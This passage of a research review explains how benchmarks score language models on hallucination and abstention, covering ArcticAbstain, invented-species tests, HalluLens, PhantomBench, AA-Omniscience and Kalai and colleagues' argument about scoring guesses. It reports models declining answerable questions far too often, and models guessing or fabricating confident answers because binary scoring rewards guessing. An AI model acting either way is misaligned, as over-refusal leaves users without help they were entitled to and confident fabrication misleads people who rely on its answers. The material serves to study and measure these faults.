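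The derived figures come from the first formula. Because the two versions have about the same number of responses, abstention accuracy is the average of the share of right answers when the correct option is present and the share of abstentions when it is missing. Astra's abstention accuracy was 0.541, and it abstained 74.1% of the time when the correct option was missing, so it was right about 34% of the time when the option was present (2 × 0.541 − 0.741). It abstained on another 63% of that version, which leaves about 3% wrong. These figures are approximate because the published accuracy is the median of three runs, while the abstention rates combine all three.

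When a correct answer was available, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 58% for Sol. But Sol answered nearly every question and got many more right. On this version of the test alone, Astra's behaviour is preferable if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one.

Reliable accuracy hides this contrast. Astra scored 0.540 and Sol 0.291, which makes Astra look little better than a coin toss. But the measure also counts answers to the second version, where every answer is wrong by design. A model that never abstained would score only 0.5, even if it always found the correct option when there was one. Of Astra's roughly 29 wrong answers in the table, 26 come from the second version.

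The F1 score has a different problem. A program that always chose "I abstain" would have an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1), higher than any of the eight models achieved. Its abstention accuracy would be 0.5, which only Astra exceeded. Either score can mislead unless it is reported with the two abstention rates.

The derived figures also suggest that models rarely abstained when an answer they could identify was missing. Sol picked the correct option on about 57% of questions, but its abstention rate rose by only two percentage points when that option was removed. If Sol's wrong answers came from guessing evenly among four options, it would also have guessed right on about 14% of questions, leaving about 43% that it could answer without guessing. It must then have chosen a wrong option on nearly all of these when the correct one was removed. Perhaps the models mostly compare the options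 and choose the most plausible one, which works well only if the correct answer is there.

### Objections to the Arctic test

A model that abstains because it can't answer is marked wrong whenever the correct option is present. This seems unfair for questions about single findings in specialised papers, where a scientist who hadn't read the paper might well abstain too. Astra's low error rate suggests that many of its abstentions were on questions it couldn't have answered. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half the questions and still got about 40% of its attempts wrong, so its abstentions were less well chosen. A further run without the abstention option would help show whether the models could have answered the questions they declined.

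The scores are inconsistent on this issue. Abstention recall counts a wrong answer in the first version as a missed chance to abstain, but abstention precision would have counted abstaining on the same question as a mistake.

The wording of the fifth option is another weakness, because "I abstain from answering" can mean "I don't know" or "none of these is right". In the second version both earn full credit, so the score does not distinguish ignorance of the subject from recognition that all four answers are false. The option "no right answer" in SciHorizon-Gene is clearer.

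Wilcox and colleagues state that no expert reviewed any of the questions, and they label them as accepted by machine but unverified. The checks may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the questions, and nobody has measured how many errors remain. A few faulty questions wouldn't explain the gap between Astra and Sol, since both answered the same ones, but they could affect a rise of two or three points.

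The false commitments in ArcticAbstain are weak evidence of how often these models would fabricate an answer in conversation, because the models had to choose from a list. A scientist who asks an open question doesn't offer the model four false answers, and a model that knows the finding can state it. As in SciHorizon-Gene, the list also includes a way to decline, which makes declining easier than it would be in conversation.

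### Invented bacteria

A question about a species that doesn't exist has no correct substantive answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test 57 models released between 2023 and 2025. The group, led from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, wanted to know whether language models could help fill gaps in databases of bacterial traits.

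Bacterial species have two-part names, such as *Escherichia coli*. The first part is the genus and the second identifies the species within it. Because the format is so regular, an invented name can easily pass for a real one. The researchers made 50 names by each of four methods:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented second part | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
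| Invented genus, real second part | *Temporibacter coli* |

Münch, Safaei and colleagues say in a web account of the test, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, that none of the names appears in any recognised database.

The models had to rate how much was known about each bacterium as "limited", "moderate" or "extensive". The researchers wrote three prompts. The first, published on the site of the group's testing software MicrobeLLM, allows only those three ratings, and the accompanying notes list "NA" as a sign of a low-quality response. That is reasonable for real species, but an honest reply about an invented one would break the instructions. The second and third prompts tell the model to reply "NA" if the species isn't real or if there is no information. The third also defines each rating in detail.

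Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku did well with all three prompts. They rated only 1.5% of the invented names under the first prompt, so they must nearly always have declined even though the prompt didn't allow it. The small model Llama 3 8B rated 98% of the names under the first prompt, 97.5% under the second, which allowed it to answer "NA", and 74% under the third, which gave detailed definitions.

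The main test used the third prompt. Of 11,399 responses, 66% were correct rejections and 33.6% gave a rating, which Münch and colleagues count as hallucination. The rest were technical failures. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 gave a rating to 2.5% of the names and Grok 4 to 4%. Larger and newer models generally did better, though GPT-4o, also a large model, had a moderate rate.

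These ratings are a narrower fault than fabrication, because the model claims that information exists without inventing any. "Limited" is especially hard to interpret, because the third prompt defines it partly by fewer than ten scientific articles, no complete genome and few or no samples in culture collections, and an invented species meets all those conditions. "Limited" is still wrong, given the instruction to answer "NA", but it is a much smaller error than "extensive". Counting only "moderate" and "extensive" lowers the weakest models' rate to about 65%, and the best models' to between 0% and 0.5%.

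The web account uses a graded score for this reason. A model earns three points for "NA", two for "limited", one for the middle rating and none for "extensive". A model that always answered "limited" would score 2 out of 3, even though its hallucination rate would be 100%.

A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect result on either scale, so it is essential to test models on real species too. Münch and colleagues also asked 22 models to rate 3,884 real species. GPT-5 nano, the best at rejecting invented names, answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models did. It may therefore have rejected four more invented names than GPT-5 because it answers "NA" more readily, not because it recognises fakes better.

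The ratings of real species had some practical use. The researchers had models predict traits such as cell shape and whether a species forms spores. Average accuracy, weighting each category of a trait equally, was 72.6% for species that a model rated "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive". The benefit depended heavily on the trait. Keeping only species rated "extensive" raised the best accuracy on Gram staining, a standard test of the cell wall, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by seven percentage points.

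### Open questions about invented things

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about invented species more naturally. They swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, checked them against the databases, and used requests such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Replies could take any form. A model judge decided whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human reviewers about 95% of the time.

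They also asked about invented businesses, events and products, and separately gave the same 13 models 5,000 short, answerable questions based on Wikipedia. The next table gives the results for five of the models, all since replaced by newer ones.

| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
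| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses and products. This fits the idea that a regular scientific name makes a fake more believable, although the researchers used different methods to make the two sets of names.

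The last column shows how often each model declined answerable questions. Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest invented names but declined more than half of the answerable questions. Claude 3 Sonnet declined just as many but still accepted most of the invented species and medicines, so a model that often declines to answer evidently can't always tell when it should.

Some acceptances were hedged. One Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant from Mexico, then added that this was all it could "confidently provide". Bang and colleagues count this as an acceptance, which seems right because the description was false. The Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they got credit for rejecting invented ones that they may not have recognised as fake.

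The way a question is phrased also affects how models answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names, including 5,901 based on science glossaries, by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small and medium-sized models gave a substantive reply to 33.4% of questions about what a term meant, but to 16.2% of questions about whether it existed. The Helmholtz prompt mentions that a species may not be real, so it is probably an easier test than a question that assumes the species exists.

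HalluLens and PhantomBench tested several of the same models, and the results for three of them differed widely. Mistral 7B accepted 94.7% of the invented species and medicines in HalluLens but gave substantive replies to only 33.9% of the questions in PhantomBench. The figures were 64.5% and 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 19.8% and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The three models rank in the same order on both tests, but their rates depend on the test as much as on the model.

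PhantomBench's definition of hallucination is also open to question, because Jung and Gonen treat any information about an invented term as false. That works for "entermolecule chemistry", but another of their terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines a real drug with a real skin condition. Explaining it as skin inflammation caused by the drug is a sensible interpretation, even if nobody has used the phrase before.

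### Missing knowledge and missing text

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested what they call epistemic honesty, which means claiming no more than one has grounds for. They used 3,000 questions with unavailable answers, divided equally into four groups: invented people, places, works and concepts; events after the model's training data ends; true but very obscure facts; and questions about a short document with the answer deleted. Only some of the questions are about science.

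A program sorted each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged correct answer or an unhedged wrong one. The overall score is a weighted average of the share of replies that abstain or hedge (30%), the share that are not unhedged wrong answers (45%), and how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unhedged answer (25%). Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of the 14 models, 0.81, with 0.74, 0.84 and 0.86 on the three parts. GPT-4o mini had the lowest overall score, 0.31.

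This scheme counts a hedged false answer as restraint, whereas Bang and colleagues would count it as an acceptance. The program that sorted the replies was also unreliable. Two people who independently labelled 560 of the replies agreed closely (kappa 0.913), but the program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.414. It did better at separating restraint from unhedged answers (0.667), though it understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and unevenly across model families. The four Claude models kept the top four places when the researchers rescored the sample with human labels, so the broad order is more trustworthy than the scores.

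The most useful comparison with the Arctic test comes from 259 of the documents, for which Şenol and colleagues put the deleted answer back and asked the same questions again. Models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there. They did both in 95.8% of the pairs. The average score on all 750 documents implies that models abstained or hedged less often on the full set, in about 91% of cases at most. That is still very different from ArcticAbstain, where removing the correct option barely changed what most models did.

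The likely reason is that a model can find out that a value is missing from a document by reading it, but has to know the subject to notice that four statements about Arctic ice are all false. The results of Şenol and colleagues are consistent with this, since models that did well on invented things also tended to do well on later events and obscure facts, but not particularly on incomplete documents. With only 14 models, though, the absence of a clear link is weak evidence. The other three groups also had no matching answerable questions, so a model could score well on restraint there simply by declining too much.

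### Checking a claim condition by condition

If models are better at noticing gaps in a text than in their own knowledge, one remedy is to give them evidence and check whether it covers the whole question. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that does this for scientific claims.

A language model first splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true, and marks the critical ones. A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates the probability that the sentence supports or contradicts it. The system keeps the highest figure of each kind, s_ent for support and s_con for contradiction, and uses fixed thresholds to label the condition supported, contradicted or missing from the evidence. It then combines the labels into an answer. Its confidence in that answer is:

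confidence = the largest value of |s_ent − s_con| among the critical conditions

If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the system abstains.

Suppose the claim is that a certain drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 80. The evidence strongly supports the first condition, that the drug lowers blood pressure (s_ent = 0.95, s_con = 0.02), but doesn't mention patients over 80 (both scores are 0.05). On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, every critical condition needs support, so the system correctly replies that there isn't enough information. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, one supported condition is enough if none is contradicted, so the system would answer "yes". Its confidence is 0.93 in both cases because the formula uses only the clearest condition. The PubMedQA rule therefore allows partial answers that ignore a qualifying condition.

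Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system with six language models and concluded that abstaining greatly reduces errors. On SciFact, the error rate fell from about 60% when the system answered everything to about 50% when it answered only the 80% of claims on which it was most confident. On PubMedQA, however, their figures show that the error rate was slightly higher for all six models when the system left out a fifth of the questions. Errors fell only when it abstained much more often.

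When the researchers switched off the evidence check on SciFact, the system gave every claim a noncommittal label by default and scored 100%. This score was possible only if "not enough information" was the reference answer to every claim scored. If the main runs used the same claims, their accuracy of about 40% means that the system made false commitments on the other 60%, declaring them supported or refuted when it should have done neither.

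Splitting claims into conditions didn't improve the results either. Without that step, accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large, while the SciFact results hardly changed. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that treating a claim as a single unit makes the system more cautious, so it answers fewer doubtful cases. But these accuracy figures cover every question, with no abstentions, so that caution can't explain the gain. Separate conditions do let a reader see which part of a claim lacks evidence, which helps when an expert will check the answer.

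## A general knowledge test and the scoring of guesses

In most tests a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for each wrong answer, as GeneTuring's overall score does. It covers far more subjects than GeneTuring, and the company keeps adding results for new models.

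### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and another asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy.

Jackson and colleagues used a program based on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to revise or drop ambiguous ones. They also tried each question on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough, so a low score is weak evidence of how a model handles everyday questions. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favour models from the same family.

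The models have no search or other tools. They are told to give just the answer, and that saying "I don't know" is better than getting it wrong. A language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

An admission of ignorance followed by a guess counts as not attempted. In one of the judge's worked examples, the question is who proposed the fake barn thought experiment, and the reply is a disclaimer followed by two suggestions, Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply gets no credit, even though Ginet is correct.

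The judge's instructions are less consistent about near misses. An answer of 100.2 million is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million. Giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is incorrect, although the instructions describe that answer as "correct but incomplete". These distinctions affect the score because an incorrect answer loses a point and a partially correct one does not.

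Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many questions wrong as right scores 0. A partial answer affects the index in the same way as an admission of ignorance. The hallucination rate uses the narrowest of the three denominators described earlier, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the model's answers are wrong.

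With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can rise even though it has made no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then answers one of the 30 correctly, the rate rises to 10/39, or 25.6%.

Any two of the measures determine the third, which makes it possible to fill in figures that the company leaves out:

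Index = 100 × [accuracy − (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate]

### First results

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort shared the best accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which puts their index scores at about 0 and −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and scored about −6.

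The models ranked differently in science than they did overall. Grok 4 did best in science, engineering and mathematics, and in health. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in the science domain but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues give each domain its own colour scale, running from the lowest score in that domain to the highest. The colours show which models lead in science, but not how often they hallucinate there or whether science is harder than law.

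Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But those figures imply a hallucination rate of more than 80%, meaning that the model usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one.

### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous or faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, and the company now calls the index the "Net Score". The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* notes that results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

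The next table shows four models on version 1.1, with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Counts are per 100 questions. The published figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 and all the figures in the "Wrong" and "Partial or declined" columns are approximate because they were calculated with the formula above.

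| Model (effort) | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives newer figures for OpenAI's models. At max effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Astra came second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it presumably got at least as many questions right as Opus 5.5. If so, its 59% hallucination rate means that it answered at most about 21% of all questions wrongly.

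Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but it fully answers fewer than half the questions. Carbon's rate is nearly three times as high, yet per 100 questions it gets ten more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong, so most users would probably prefer it.

The old version of the test allows a similar comparison between Argon and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for Astra, but overall scores of 42 and 43. Astra got 13 more questions right per 100 but also gave about 11 more wrong answers, and the two differences nearly cancel out in the overall score.

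A model that knows little can also have a very low rate. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the old version's leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with model size, so this model probably got few questions right and declined most of the others.

The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's fell from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Some of Argon's apparent errors may have been faults in the old questions. A cautious model makes few errors of its own, so faulty questions would inflate its rate by a larger proportion. Format may matter too, since Astra abstained on 63% of the Arctic questions that included a correct option.

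### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, quoted earlier for its definition, summarises a research paper of the same name by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). The paper traces hallucination to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and to the tests developers use afterwards to improve and compare models.

They argue that pretraining would lead a model to make errors even if the training text contained none. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but people's birthdays don't. If the text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text, and any date it gives will nearly always be wrong.

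To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with checking. Any model that generates text can also serve as a checker, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Test this checker on a mixture of half valid statements and half randomly chosen false ones. If it often fails to tell them apart, the model must also generate false statements:

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in checking − |V|/|E| − δ

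|V| is the number of valid answers and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For an unknown birthday, a checker can do no better than chance, an error rate of 50%. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the formula gives a generating error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, minus δ. That is also how often a random guess at a birthday is wrong.

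The share of birthday statements that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a new statement will give a birthday the model has never seen. This works because removing a statement at random leaves its birthday missing from the rest of the text only if it appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

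A measurement reported in only one paper resembles a birthday, which may be why models so often fabricate answers to specialised scientific questions. But a birthday can't be estimated from other people's birthdays, whereas a chemist can often estimate a compound's melting point from those of similar compounds, and a model may be able to do the same. The bound also applies only to models that imitate their training text, not to one that has learned to say "I don't know" when a fact is unfamiliar.

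Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training might fail to teach models to admit ignorance because of how answers are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. A developer who selects models by such scores will favour those that guess. Most of the widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

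Deducting a point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models compared earlier. On accuracy alone, o4-mini narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with the deduction o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others. Artificial Analysis has taken a small step towards this in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the "non-hallucination rate" (one minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. The 5% also rewards honesty imperfectly, since a model that declined every question would get all of it.

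The argument about scoring shows that guessing raises scores on most tests, but it doesn't show that this is the main reason models guess. Leading developers all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience range from 4% to nearly 70%. Something else must explain much of that difference, most likely each company's training choices.

### When a guess is worth making

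Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t).

Suppose the model's answer has a probability q of being right. Its average score from answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats declining if the expected score for answering, q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0. The two qt terms cancel, leaving q > t. The model should therefore answer only when q, its chance of being right, is greater than t.

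With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.4), and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

The one-point deduction in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version might deduct only half a point, which would lower the break-even confidence to one third and encourage more guessing. They were concerned that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in 2025. The best scores are now around 50, so this is no longer much of a problem, and version 1.1 still deducts a full point.

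A 50% threshold may be too low for scientific work. A user can estimate a suitable penalty by comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves one hour and a wrong one wastes eight, the penalty should be 8, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 8/9 (about 89%).

Which model scores highest depends on the penalty. The next table shows the same four models' scores with no penalty, with the one-point penalty of AA-Omniscience and with a nine-point penalty.

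| Model (effort) | No penalty | One point (t = 0.5) | Nine points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 46 | about −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 46 | about 29 |

Fable 5.1 leads if wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon if they lose one point and Argon if they lose nine. Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of about four points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 80%. The last column is a rough guide at best, because the AA-Omniscience prompt gives no specific penalty. Models told that a wrong answer would lose nine points might have declined to answer more often.

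### Objections to penalising wrong answers

The rule helps only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. Suppose t is 0.8, so a wrong answer loses four points. A model that is 90% confident will answer, but if only 70% of such answers are right, it will lose an average of half a point on each (0.7 − 0.3 × 4). There is some reason to worry about such overconfidence, because Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4 in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after further training.

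They reply that a model doesn't need to state its confidence as a number. A tester can ask the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions but with greater accuracy as the threshold rises. An overconfident model would do badly on this test, but ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal the problem.

Average accuracy is not enough for this check. Imagine a model that is certain of 60 answers out of 100, declines 10 questions and guesses on the other 30 with a 25% chance of being right. It will get about 67 or 68 right and 22 or 23 wrong, much like Fable 5.1. Three quarters of its answers are right, well above the 50% that a one-point penalty requires. Yet it scores 45 on average, when it would have scored 60 by declining to guess. The published AA-Omniscience totals don't separate confident answers from guesses, so they can't show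 whether Fable 5.1 is making this mistake.

The totals also don't show whether a model misjudges its confidence or judges it well and guesses anyway. The difference matters because a clearer instruction might help in the second case but probably not in the first.

A penalty can also make a model too reluctant to answer. At a threshold of t = 0.9, a model should decline a question even if it has an 85% chance of being right, but an expert who could check the answer in a minute would rather have it. Kalai and colleagues partly address this by proposing that each question state the threshold, so that the same model can be cautious in one setting and freer in another. Testing whether models can adjust well to the stated threshold requires scoring them at more than one penalty.

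In KGHaluBench (2026), another test of factual knowledge, two models with equal knowledge had hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67% because one declined to answer more often. The more cautious model seems clearly preferable, since it knew just as much and misled the user less. But three other models declined about half the questions, which would frustrate users if the models could have answered many of them.

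Requiring a model to answer the questions it declined, as in the Arctic test, is one way to find out whether it declines too often. If it then gets 30% of them right, declining was the better choice under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, because each forced answer loses 0.4 points on average. Under a quarter-point penalty, which might suit a researcher looking for leads to check, each forced answer would gain about 0.13 points on average, so the model declined too often.

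## Aerospace researchers judging answers about their own papers

Most of the tests described so far have a fixed reference answer, which makes marking quick but limits the faults that markers can record. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues, from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center, took the slower approach of having scientists and engineers ask a system open questions about their own papers, then explain in their own words what was wrong with the answers. The article describes in unusual detail how the team turned these comments into an error taxonomy.

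### Building the schema

The system used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model small enough to run on the team's own computers. For each question, a search program found the 12 sentences closest to it in meaning, added key phrases from them to the question, and kept searching until it had 60 sentences. The model received these sentences instead of whole papers, with instructions to answer only from them, cite the paper and section, and indicate if they didn't contain the answer. Answering from passages found by a search is called retrieval-augmented generation. Before running the system, the team corrected the text of the papers by hand so that jumbled columns or broken equations wouldn't cause errors.

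In the first phase, two of the study's authors wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers. One worked on aircraft noise and the other on ways of inspecting materials without damaging them. Each commented on the answers to their own questions and coded the faults. The system's developer also coded the answers to all 68 questions. Of the resulting 49 codes, the experts and the developer both used 20, only the experts used 15 and only the developer used 14.

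One question asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer described a test in which 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. It left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned about improving the array. The developer and the expert both noted that something important was missing, but only the expert also recorded a fault in the order of events.

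However, the codes don't show that experts notice more. Only the developer used certain codes, including "missed main point" and "ignored whole section", and some of the experts' own codes, such as "complete" and "accurate", don't describe faults.

The whole team then grouped the codes in three two-hour meetings. They dropped the ones about misleading answers because many different errors can mislead a reader. They ended up with seven categories containing 20 error patterns, and an answer could have more than one.

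In the second phase, ten other researchers at NASA Langley each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. They thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time, then judged them again using a checklist of more than 30 questions based on the schema.

All seven categories reappeared in the free comments. Martin-Boyle and colleagues say they arrived at them afresh from the new data, but their method description says they reused existing codes wherever these fitted. The result would be stronger if somebody who had never seen the schema had sorted the comments. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also report no inter-rater agreement for either phase.

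### The seven categories

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Giving differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, when the paper's range was 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Expanding "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" |
| Incomplete answer | Naming four microphone measurements without their conditions |
| Question interpretation | Describing the uses of diffractive optics when asked how they are made |
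| Synthesis issue | Describing a theme of "all three papers" when the question covered four |
| Formatting issue | Referring to points A and B without defining them |
| System failure | Saying that a paper didn't state the design it was written to explain |

BVI stands for blade–vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade makes noise as it meets the swirling air left by another blade. The question was whether a particular simplification would make calculations of this noise less accurate. The model expanded the abbreviation wrongly and then discussed "monopole" terms, which describe the noise of a blade pushing air aside. BVI noise belongs with the "dipole" terms, which describe the noise from forces on the blade. The model ended by saying that the effect on accuracy was unclear from the text provided. Its answer therefore contained both a fabrication and an admission of ignorance, and a reader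 could not tell from the admission that the earlier explanation was wrong.

Some of the categories overlap. When one expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the system listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but not diffraction. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a hallucination, but it would fit equally well under incorrect answers. They also use the same wrong symbol in an equation as an example of both an incorrect answer and a formatting issue. Since an answer can have several labels, the overlap does little harm when an expert reviews a single answer, but it matters more when counting how often each fault occurs.

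### Incorrect and incomplete answers

An answer can be wrong without being incomplete, or incomplete without being wrong. The question about lead from the beginning of this report, which asked for its transition temperature and the effect of a magnetic field, gives an invented example of each combination:

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "About 7.2 kelvin, and a magnetic field lowers it." | "About 7.2 kelvin." |
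| Incorrect | "14 kelvin, and a magnetic field lowers it." | "14 kelvin." |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate wrong answers from incomplete ones because the two faults need different remedies. A reader who suspects that an answer is wrong has to check its numbers, equations and citations against the source. If the answer is only incomplete, a follow-up question may be enough, and a developer might fix the fault by improving how the system extracts details from tables and figures. Tests that count an incomplete answer as wrong hide this difference.

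The microphone example in the table of categories is the kind of partial answer that matters most to specialists. The question was how engineers had characterised the microphones' performance before using them. The system correctly named four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and background noise. It left out details given in the paper, including the frequency and sound pressure at which the engineers measured sensitivity, the equipment they used for frequency response, and the setting and procedure for measuring noise. The experts considered the answer misleading without these details, because the results depend on them.

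The same example shows that completeness depends partly on the reader. The question didn't explicitly ask for the test conditions, and a student might have been satisfied with the four names, but an engineer comparing the microphones with another set would have needed the conditions too.

Longer answers aren't a reliable remedy. Eight of the ten experts in the second phase complained that answers lacked detail and eight that they were too wordy, so at least six made both complaints. One answer gave three limitations of a method for modelling satellites, all to do with the amount of computing required. It missed the one the expert was looking for, which was that the number of satellite combinations grows exponentially.

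### True answers to a different question

One expert asked how diffractive optics are made and got an account of what they do and where they are useful. The expert said nearly all of the answer was true, but it didn't explain how to make them. Another asked about the results of an experiment and got the design goals.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this "question redirection". It differs from a partial answer, which covers at least some of what the reader asked. It is hard to detect automatically, because a program that checked each sentence against the paper would find nothing wrong.

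They distinguish redirection from misinterpretation, in which the system answers wrongly because it misunderstands the question. For example, one expert asked how researchers had reconciled real air traffic data with simulated data so that they could compare the two. The expert meant how they had converted the data to a common form, but the system explained how they had made the simulation more realistic. This distinction is less convincing, since a misunderstanding could equally have caused the answer about optics, and the reviewer sees only the text.

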